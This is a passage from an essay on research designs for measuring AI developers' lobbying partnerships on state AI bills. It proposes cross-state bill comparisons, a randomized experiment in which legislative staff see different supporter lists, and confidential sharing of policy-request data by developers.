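Comparing bills across states would also help. Legislators in several states often introduce similar AI bills in the same year, and a developer may have a local partner in one state and lobby alone in another. Researchers should compare how much each bill changed after its introduction, because one state may have started with a stricter draft. They would need dozens of bills to allow for differences between governors, parties and local industries, including bills that never reached a vote, or they would miss partnerships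 that succeeded by blocking a bill.

An experiment could test the theory of the unlikely ally more directly. Researchers could send legislative staff the same summary of an invented bill with randomly assigned lists of supporters. Some would see only a developer, some would see the developer with a trade association, and others would see the developer with a children's charity. A fourth group would see the charity and learn that the developer funds it. Because the lists were assigned at random, selection could not explain a difference in the staff's answers. The experiment would measure only first impressions, and a legislator's vote depends on much more.

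Developers have the information outsiders lack most, including which campaigns they abandoned and which partners refused to join. They could give independent researchers a confidential list of each year's policy requests before anyone knew the results, and let the researchers publish success rates without naming partners. A developer that expected its partnerships to look useful would have a reason to agree, so researchers would also need to report which companies declined.
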